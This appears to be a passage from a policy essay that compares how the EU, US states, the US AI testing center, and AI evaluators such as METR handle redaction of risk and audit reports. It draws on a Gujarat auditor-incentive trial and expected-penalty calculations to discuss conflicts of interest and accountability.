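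The Ombudsman disagreed. She wrote that platforms can enable identity theft, sexual violence and violations of children's rights, and that the rapid development of AI tools makes timely information about such risks more important. On May 7, 2026, she closed the case with a finding of maladministration. Her findings are not legally binding (MLex, *Refusal of access to X risk report under EU digital law*, 2026), and the Commission has not released the missing passages in response.

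Fanta had warned that if the Commission always refuses such requests, the public cannot challenge the platforms' redactions, because the DSA gives readers no procedure for doing so.

### What an individual examination can show

Reading a document before deciding doesn't always lead to its release. In December 2025, the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the refusal by the European Commission to give public access* dealt with the Commission's correspondence with Romanian authorities about the country's annulled 2024 presidential election. It was part of two open DSA investigations, and the Commission again relied on a general presumption against disclosure. The Ombudsman's staff read the correspondence and found operational details that Romania had supplied in confidence. She accepted the refusal but regretted that the Commission had not said how many documents there were.

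The Romanian correspondence contained another government's confidential information, and no law required anyone to publish it. X, by contrast, had to publish its report, which was an account of its own risks. A general presumption applies to both alike. The Commission also refused a request for Wikipedia's 2023 risk assessment in October 2024, according to AsktheEU's *Wikipedia DSA risk assessment* (2024).

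As of December 2025, no EU court had recognized a general presumption for DSA investigations, but the Commission had written one into its internal rules a year earlier. Privacy International's *How New EU Access to Documents Rules Can Reduce Transparency* reports that an internal briefing note described the new list of presumptions as "codifying" existing case law, although no judgment on the DSA supported that description.

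The environmental group ClientEarth challenged the rules in court in September 2025, according to Agence Europe's *NGO ClientEarth taking European Commission to EU Court of Justice* (2025). A challenge by De Capitani and others was already pending, and neither case appears to have been decided yet. The closest ruling concerned the Digital Markets Act, a related competition law. In February 2026 the EU's General Court rejected a request for documents from a lawyer for ByteDance, then TikTok's owner. The judges relied on the exception for court proceedings, according to Comte's *ByteDance’s lawyer sees request for DMA documents rejected by EU judges* (2026), so the ruling doesn't settle whether the Commission can presume that a whole DSA file is secret.

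### The pause in the US center's reports

X had to publish some version of its report whatever the Commission did. The United States does not similarly require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small unit of the Commerce Department that tests AI models, to publish any version of the reports it writes. If the government withholds one, the public may not get even a redacted version.

On June 9, 2026, The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that Trump administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told the center to pause public reports on its model reviews. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarizes the story, the pause would last while the administration carried out a new executive order on AI. The center would keep testing models and sharing its results within the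 government.

The reported reason was concern that people could misuse advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The White House did not confirm this. Its spokeswoman told the Journal only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

Security is a reasonable ground for keeping some test results secret. If a report showed that one model was unusually good at breaking into industrial control systems, criminals would know which model to use. Details of the tests could help a developer train a model to pass them without making it safer. The center also tests models before release, and companies might not hand over unreleased models voluntarily if they expected the government to publish the results.

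But these arguments apply to particular details and models. The center could publish its overall conclusions without the test questions, or delay publication until a company had fixed a weakness. The reported instruction, like the Commission's general presumption, covered a whole category of documents. The accounts of the June pause mention no published test like the one the NRC applies to nuclear filings.

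### What the center has published since

A Republican senator, Ted Budd, objected within weeks. On June 30, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) announced his letter, which emphasized the center's work on risks from Chinese models. *CAISI Letter* (Budd, 2026) asked the administration to let the center publish "to the extent possible," which leaves room to withhold real secrets, and argued that the center's research helps American developers compete. Budd addressed the letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, and sent only a copy to the commerce secretary, who formally oversees the center.

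The pause was partial. The center's publications page at NIST, its parent institute, lists assessments of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16 and August 14, both after the pause was reported. It is not clear whether the center has published anything similar about a leading American model since June.

Such a difference could have an innocent explanation. Anyone can download and test these Chinese models, so a report reveals little that an attacker couldn't find out, while an American company may have shared an unreleased model in confidence. But a government that wanted to embarrass foreign competitors and protect its own companies would also publish more about Chinese models, and outsiders can't tell from the list of publications which motive it had.

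The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has also stopped publishing some findings about Chinese models. On August 13, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to the commerce secretary to ask why the center no longer published information on the models' propaganda and censorship (Khanna, 2026). The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026) describes this material as missing from the center's latest publication.

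Fear of cyberattacks and biological weapons would be a poor reason to withhold findings about propaganda. The center may have dropped the tests because it lacked staff or leadership. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an AP report from November. Unlike a developer that redacts a document under SB 53, the center does not have to explain the omission.

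On November 8, AP still described the center as having stopped publishing its research. That description is too broad, given the assessments of Z.ai's models, but it suggests that the pause on at least some reports had outlasted the main work on the executive order.

### A framework only the participants can read

The executive order called for a framework under which companies could voluntarily give the government access to their models up to 30 days before wider release. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days. The White House said on August 3 that the framework was final, but *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House had not disclosed the document, the measures it would use or when testing would begin.

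According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, the White House planned to show the details only to participating companies. The order classifies the process for measuring models' advanced cyber abilities. It doesn't require publication of the rest of the framework, but Axios mentions nothing in it that forbids publication.

Axios also reported that the framework was expected to set rules on confidentiality, intellectual property and nondisclosure. Those rules would show who controls the findings, including whether a company needs permission to publish the government's results about its own model, and whether the government can warn the public about a dangerous model over the company's objection. METR's reports describe such terms at the front, and the rules for DSA audits are public, but outsiders don't know what the government and the companies have agreed in the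 American program.

The White House could keep the cyber tests classified and still release the rules on who may see and publish the results. Those rules would reveal very little about how to misuse a model. The White House declined to comment to Axios on its plans.

A group of Democratic senators asked the White House to explain how it assesses advanced models and limits access to them (MLex, *US Senate Democrats ask White House for clarity*, 2026). In September, more than two dozen organizations from the left and right asked for the framework to be released (Gold, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, 2026). It was still unpublished on September 10, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

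### Testers who report to the White House

The center's independence was in question even before the pause. In April the administration removed the center's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes this partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic, where Burns used to work. Earlier in the year the administration had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". In May the Commerce Department removed details of the center's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website without explanation. Burns's replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since.

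In October, The Information reported that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official said the center had struggled to coordinate with the Commerce Department and needed to be closer to where the administration makes decisions on AI. By then the center had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. AP reported in November that the center's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

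Critics told AP they feared officials could alter or tone down the center's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money. Both could be right, since a better-funded center could run better tests and still publish less of what it found.

There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a finding, but a political office can have many reasons to hold back a report on an American model. The report might contain dangerous details, embarrass a company the president supports, or undermine his request in September that AI companies practice "tremendous self-policing". A favorable report on Anthropic could also be awkward because the administration is in a dispute with the company. A regulator that only judges redactions has fewer such motives, and its decision can be compared with the reasons the company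 gave.

The Commission had to check X's redactions, but it was also investigating X and wanted to protect its investigation file. It still had to answer Fanta in writing. The Ombudsman could not overrule the refusal, but her staff could read the report and criticize the decision. In Washington, members of Congress have written letters. Journalists could request the center's reports under the Freedom of Information Act, but the act exempts classified information and companies' trade secrets. A request to the administration to lift the pause would probably reach Cairncross, who reportedly helped impose it.

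## Conflicts of interest and expertise compared across the cases

In Washington, the officials who control the test results also decide whether anyone outside the government may read them. The other regimes divide redaction powers among a company, an outside evaluator and a public authority.

| Power | DSA audits | SB 53 | Anthropic's risk reports | METR's own reports | NRC filings | FRONTIER Act (bill) | US center's tests |
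|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propose | Platform | Developer | Anthropic | Company | Company, under oath | Developer | Officials |
| Approve | Platform; Commission can object later | Developer | Anthropic | Company, for non-public facts | NRC | Developer; Under Secretary can review some cuts | Officials |
| Mark | Platform | Developer | Anthropic | METR, if material | Company | Developer | No known rule |
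| Explain | Platform, to regulators only | Developer, to the public | Anthropic, briefly; a reviewer may comment | METR, if material | Company, to the NRC | Developer, to the public in compliance audits | No known rule |
| See the full text | Auditor, Commission, national regulator | Developer; attorney general through legal action | Many employees; a reviewer, if there is one | METR and the company | NRC; some outsiders under protective orders | Auditor or verifier; Under Secretary | Government agencies |
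| Punish | Commission, up to 6% of turnover | Attorney general, up to $1 million per violation | Nobody directly | Nobody directly | Prosecutors, for a false oath | Up to $1 million per violation per day | Nobody |

Illinois would have almost the same column as California, except that an outside auditor also reads the full text. New York City has no column because it decided in advance what its hiring audits contain, so employers have very little to redact.

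The row on approval is the most important. Only the NRC has to agree before a company can withhold something. No auditor or evaluator in any of the seven regimes can refuse a redaction. They can at most object to it, even though they know best whether the passage matters to the conclusions.

### One estimate under every regime

Suppose an auditor finds that a developer's new model used eight times as much effective compute as its last one. The auditor considers the increase modest and concludes that a hidden leap in ability is unlikely. Anthropic redacted a similar estimate from its 2025 pilot report. Rather than redact the figure, the developer could publish a range, such as "between five and ten times".

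Under the DSA, the estimate would come up only if the model was part of a very large platform, for example as its chatbot. The platform would decide whether to redact the figure. It could easily show that few people know the figure and that publishing it would cause harm, but it would also have to weigh its own interest in secrecy against the public's interest in knowing about the risk. The public would probably see an unexplained black bar, while the Commission would see the figure and the platform's reasons for redacting it.

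In California, the developer would decide whether the redaction was necessary to protect a trade secret, without having to consider the public interest. If it removed the estimate from a published document, it would have to say something like "we removed the growth in training compute because it is a trade secret". But SB 53 requires only summaries, so a developer that never included the estimate in its summary would not have to explain the omission.

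From 2028, an outside auditor will write the report in Illinois, so the estimate could at least appear in the original if it was relevant to the developer's compliance. However, the state's law lets a developer restrict the auditor's note-taking to protect trade secrets, so an auditor could read the estimate and still be unable to reproduce it accurately.

Anthropic would decide what to redact from its own risk report, and its policy lists grounds for redaction without requiring the company to weigh them against the public interest. If an outside reviewer read the full text, the public could also learn that the estimate existed and whether it was material, as happened in the pilot.

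If METR wrote the report, the company could remove the figure simply because it was non-public. METR would keep its conclusion and would describe the redaction if it thought the figure was important. Apollo's terms with OpenAI forbid redactions made simply because a finding is unfavorable, but they would not prevent this one, because a developer would want to hide its rate of growth from rivals whether the figure was alarming or reassuring.

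No AI regulator licenses models the way the NRC licenses reactors. If one did, and followed the NRC's rule, it would weigh the harm to the developer against the public's right to know the basis for the license. If the regulator had approved the model largely because the increase was modest, the public would have a strong claim to see the figure, or at least a range.

Under New York City's approach, lawmakers would decide before any estimate was made that developers had to publish their growth in effective compute. But that figure depends on how a company measures improvements in its algorithms, so without a standard method, a developer could choose whichever one gave the most reassuring result.

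Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would redact first, and the Under Secretary would have the full report. If the estimate was in a verifier's assessment and an official asked for a review, the Under Secretary would decide whether the redaction was reasonably necessary. Replacing the estimate with a range might protect the trade secret well enough, in which case removing the whole passage would have been more than was reasonably necessary.

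If the US center had made the estimate, officials would decide by a test they have not published, and the public might not even learn that a report existed.

The public would therefore be most likely to see the exact figure under a rule like the NRC's or New York City's. The other regimes differ mainly in whether readers know that an estimate is missing and whether anyone independent of the developer has seen it. Publishing a range would often be a good compromise, but METR can only ask for one.

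### The company's knowledge and motives

Developers have an advantage in judging what is secret, because an outsider might not know that two harmless-looking numbers together reveal the cost of a training run. A White House official argued more broadly for relying on the companies' expertise, saying that "these people are not 12-year-olds" (Curi, 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*).

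Companies have the expertise to identify real trade secrets, but that expertise also helps them present embarrassing findings as trade secrets. The more technical the claim, the fewer people can contradict it. Henry Papadatos, the director of SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, told Curi that the companies' voluntary transparency was good but depended on their goodwill, which was not enough.

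Companies also influence a report before anyone redacts it. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, argue that developers largely control what evaluators assess, who does the testing, who pays and how people interpret the results. A strict rule on redaction would leave most of that control in place, and could encourage a company to show the evaluator less to avoid having to justify redactions.

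The company should therefore propose redactions, because others would miss real secrets. That is a weak argument for letting it approve them too.

### Evaluators' ties to the companies

An evaluator knows which evidence its conclusions depend on, but it may have reasons not to object when that evidence is redacted. METR, for example, takes no fees from leading AI developers but needs access to their models, data and staff.

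Personal ties can also matter. Curi reported that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR's spokesperson said Christiano joined after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee also left to work at METR. None of this shows that anyone softened a finding. Companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community had always been small. Former employees of AI companies may be better at spotting a weak excuse for secrecy.

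Kalkar and colleagues worry about shared opinions between evaluators and developers as much as friendships. An evaluator who agrees with the developer about which risks matter may sincerely consider a redaction immaterial when a reader with other concerns would not. Disclosing financial interests would not reveal this kind of bias.

The Illinois audits could worsen the shortage of independent experts. The law forbids auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other and bans fees that depend on the audit's result. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) warns that financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or the required independence. The developer will still choose and pay the auditor, so an auditor who complains about redactions could lose next year's contract.

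An evaluator with other work can be less cautious. Buck, of Redwood Research, discussed this conflict of interest on the forum LessWrong with a reader who compared evaluators to Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. Buck found it concerning but said Redwood depends little on official relationships with developers. Losing them, Buck said, would be "a bummer" but would not threaten Redwood's existence.

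### What happened when Gujarat changed who paid the auditors

Audited companies in the Indian state of Gujarat once chose and paid their own auditors, much as companies do under the DSA. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomized trial that tested whether a different arrangement would make the audits more accurate.

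Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to submit yearly environmental audits. Auditors visited each plant three times a year, measured pollutants in its air and water emissions, and reported to both the plant and the state regulator. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its certification for false reports. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, so many auditors were probably skipping measurements.

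The study covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat over two years, 2009 and 2010. About half of them kept the old system. For the others, the researchers and the regulator introduced four reforms:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee, initially 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20 percent of the readings.
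- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how closely their readings matched the rechecks.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the legal limit. They reported 7 percent of readings for particles from boiler chimneys as above the limit, whereas rechecks found 59 percent. The reforms reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more accurately under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

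Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with the reductions concentrated among the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an accurate report. When the regulator acted against plants at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off their utilities over 70 percent of the time, compared with under 10 percent for plants less than 50 percent above the limit.

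In 2015 Gujarat's regulator began requiring random assignment of auditors, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* by J-PAL, a network of economists who run randomized trials. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* reports that the new rules also require the auditors' work to be double-checked.

The Gujarat trial is good evidence that auditors' incentives affect their honesty, but it measured false reporting rather than redaction. The auditors wrote down wrong numbers, whereas an AI company that redacts a report removes information that may be accurate. The trial therefore cannot show how often a dependent evaluator accepts a redaction it should have opposed. Redactions are also harder to check than emissions readings, which a second engineer can repeat, because two competent evaluators may disagree about whether a redacted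 passage was material.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the reforms as a package, so they could not separate the effect of each one experimentally. Auditors reported higher pollution once their pay depended on accuracy, which suggests that the bonus helped. But the reforms did not persuade more plants to submit audits, and about 30 percent of plants in the study submitted none in a given year. Better auditors alone would not solve New York City's problem with employers that publish nothing.

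### Which reforms would transfer to AI

Paying auditors from a central fund would help those who depend on fees. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine. They also want standard contract terms, so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor. But a central fund would not give METR or any other evaluator access to developers' systems. A law would have to require that access, as the FRONTIER Act would for the largest developers.

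Randomly assigning evaluators would be harder while so few organizations can do the work. An evaluator also needs time to learn how a developer's systems fit together. For complex settings such as financial audits, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year at a time, which would probably suit AI too.

Rechecking might be the easiest reform to adapt. A regulator could choose one in five redacted reports at random and have a second evaluator compare the full and public versions. If the second evaluator found that the redactions made the report misleading, the first would have to explain why it had not objected. Evaluators would have a reason to resist misleading redactions in every report, since they wouldn't know which ones the regulator would choose. The second evaluator would need the full text, which developers now share only voluntarily.

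### Regulators' powers and limits

A regulator can get information without a company's goodwill, but it needs people who can understand that information, as New York City's poor record on audits of hiring tools shows. Illinois offers one way to pay for that expertise by requiring each large developer to cover its share of what the state spends on administering the law. But even excellent staff might see only the redacted audit reports. Legislators in Illinois evidently thought the state might sometimes obtain an unredacted report, because they exempted any in officials' possession from public records requests.

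A regulator with expertise can still have its own reasons for secrecy, such as the Commission's investigation of X. A rule that gives the full text to several bodies makes it harder for any one of them to hide a finding.

Kalkar and colleagues propose that the company and a body that supervises evaluators both receive the full report, and that a regulator or court see it if the company had to fix a problem. A neutral arbitrator would make binding decisions when a company refused an evaluator access to information. The public would receive a statement of the evaluation's scope, overall result and limits. The proposal is strong on access but weak on publication, because the public statement would not have to include any of the evidence and would usually tell readers less than METR's publications do.

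California's SB 813, enacted in September 2026, lets a state agency designate verification organizations that demonstrate expertise and independence. The law does not require developers to hire one, so it may improve the supply of qualified evaluators without giving them any access.

### Should evaluators vouch for evidence that readers cannot see?

When a company redacts important evidence, the evaluator can still publish a conclusion based on it. Buck calls it "evidence-laundering" when an evaluator's conclusion relies on facts that are not in its report, though Buck does not mean the term as a criticism and will probably replace it.

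Readers who cannot check an evaluator's claim that compute grew eightfold have to trust the number, but they can decide for themselves what it means. If the evaluator writes only that it has seen the number and found it reassuring, they have to trust its interpretation as well.

Brundage and colleagues argue for such vouching because many details about safety and security are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret, and because other industries already rely on auditors who examine private information and publish conclusions. An evaluator that refused to use private evidence would also lose much of its ability to correct the company. METR's correction on training pressure in the 2025 pilot relied on such evidence.

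The argument depends on whether readers have good reason to trust the evaluator. A financial auditor works to established accounting standards that another auditor can also apply. Cotra points out that there is no comparable standard for the risk of losing control of AI. Readers also can't tell whether an evaluator accepted a weak argument because it was persuasive or because the evaluator wanted to be invited back.

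Some groups, such as AI Lab Watch, instead rate companies using only public information. Anyone can check the reasoning in these groups' reports, and the companies can't redact them. But the groups have to decide how to treat missing evidence. According to Buck, if a group makes its best guess, a company that is doing surprisingly badly benefits from staying silent; if the group assumes the worst, companies have a reason to disclose more, but the ratings may be wrong. AI Lab Watch at first gave Google a poor rating for security partly because Google disclosed little about it, and some people at Google DeepMind found the ratings less credible as a result.

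The same dilemma applies to the redacted compute estimate. A rater who assumed that compute had grown a hundredfold would give the developer a reason to publish the true figure. But if growth had been modest, the assumption would mislead readers, and the developer's staff, who knew the figure, would probably stop taking the rating seriously.

Kalkar and colleagues suggest avoiding guesswork by treating "insufficient evidence" as a valid finding. An evaluator could publish two conclusions, one based on the public evidence alone and another reached after seeing the private evidence. For the compute estimate, it might write: "The published evidence does not rule out a large leap in ability. We think a leap is unlikely, mainly because of a growth estimate that the developer removed." METR came close to this when it reviewed Anthropic's employee survey, agreeing that the risk was low but saying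 the report had not established it.

If a report gave one conclusion based on the public evidence and another that also used the private evidence, readers could see how much they were taking on trust. This would not make the second conclusion more reliable, which would require someone else to see the private evidence. Vouching for unpublished evidence is easier to defend when that evidence is narrow in scope and a second evaluator or a regulator has read it. It is much harder to defend in a report like METR's November assessment, which lacks most of the best evidence.

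Buck points out that evaluators, including METR and the UK's AI Security Institute, are like companies in withholding some of their own information when they test models for dangerous abilities. An evaluator might withhold its test questions so that developers can't train models to pass. This is a good reason, but withholding the questions also makes the evaluator's mistakes harder to find. Rules on redaction should therefore require both evaluators and companies to explain what they withhold.

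### What an improper redaction might cost

A company deciding whether to hide a bad finding might weigh the gain against the expected penalty. *California SB 53* (2025) caps civil penalties at $1 million per violation, while the DSA's maximum fine is 6 percent of worldwide annual turnover.

Suppose a company with $10 billion in annual turnover makes one improper redaction, and the regulator always imposes the maximum penalty if it finds and proves a violation.

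expected penalty = chance that the regulator finds and proves the violation × maximum penalty

| Chance of detection and proof | SB 53: maximum of $1 million | DSA: maximum of $600 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $1,000 | $600,000 |
| 1% | $10,000 | $6 million |
| 10% | $100,000 | $60 million |
| 50% | $500,000 | $300 million |
| 100% | $1 million | $600 million |

If hiding the finding would earn the company an extra $5 million, the expected DSA fine would exceed that gain once the chance of detection and proof passed about 0.8 percent. Under SB 53, the company would still be $4 million ahead even if it were certain to be penalized. The California State Assembly recorded the removal of an earlier $10 million maximum for the worst repeat violations. Under that maximum, the expected penalty would have exceeded the gain if the chance of detection and proof were above 50 percent.

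The chance of detection also differs, because the Commission receives the full text and California's attorney general normally does not. If the chances were 10 percent in the EU and 1 percent in California, the expected penalties would be $60 million and $10,000, a ratio of 6,000 to 1.

These figures exaggerate the difference in practice. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, and there is no public sign that the Commission has ever fined a platform for an improper redaction. If companies believe it never will, the size of the fine hardly matters. If the chance of a fine were 0.1 percent, the expected penalty under the DSA would be lower than a guaranteed $1 million penalty in California.

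The calculation also leaves out bad publicity and legal costs, which could worry a company more than SB 53's penalty. If a court counted ten redactions in one report as separate violations, the maximum penalty in California would be $10 million. Illinois allows up to $3 million for each violation after the first, which would still be small for a company of this size.
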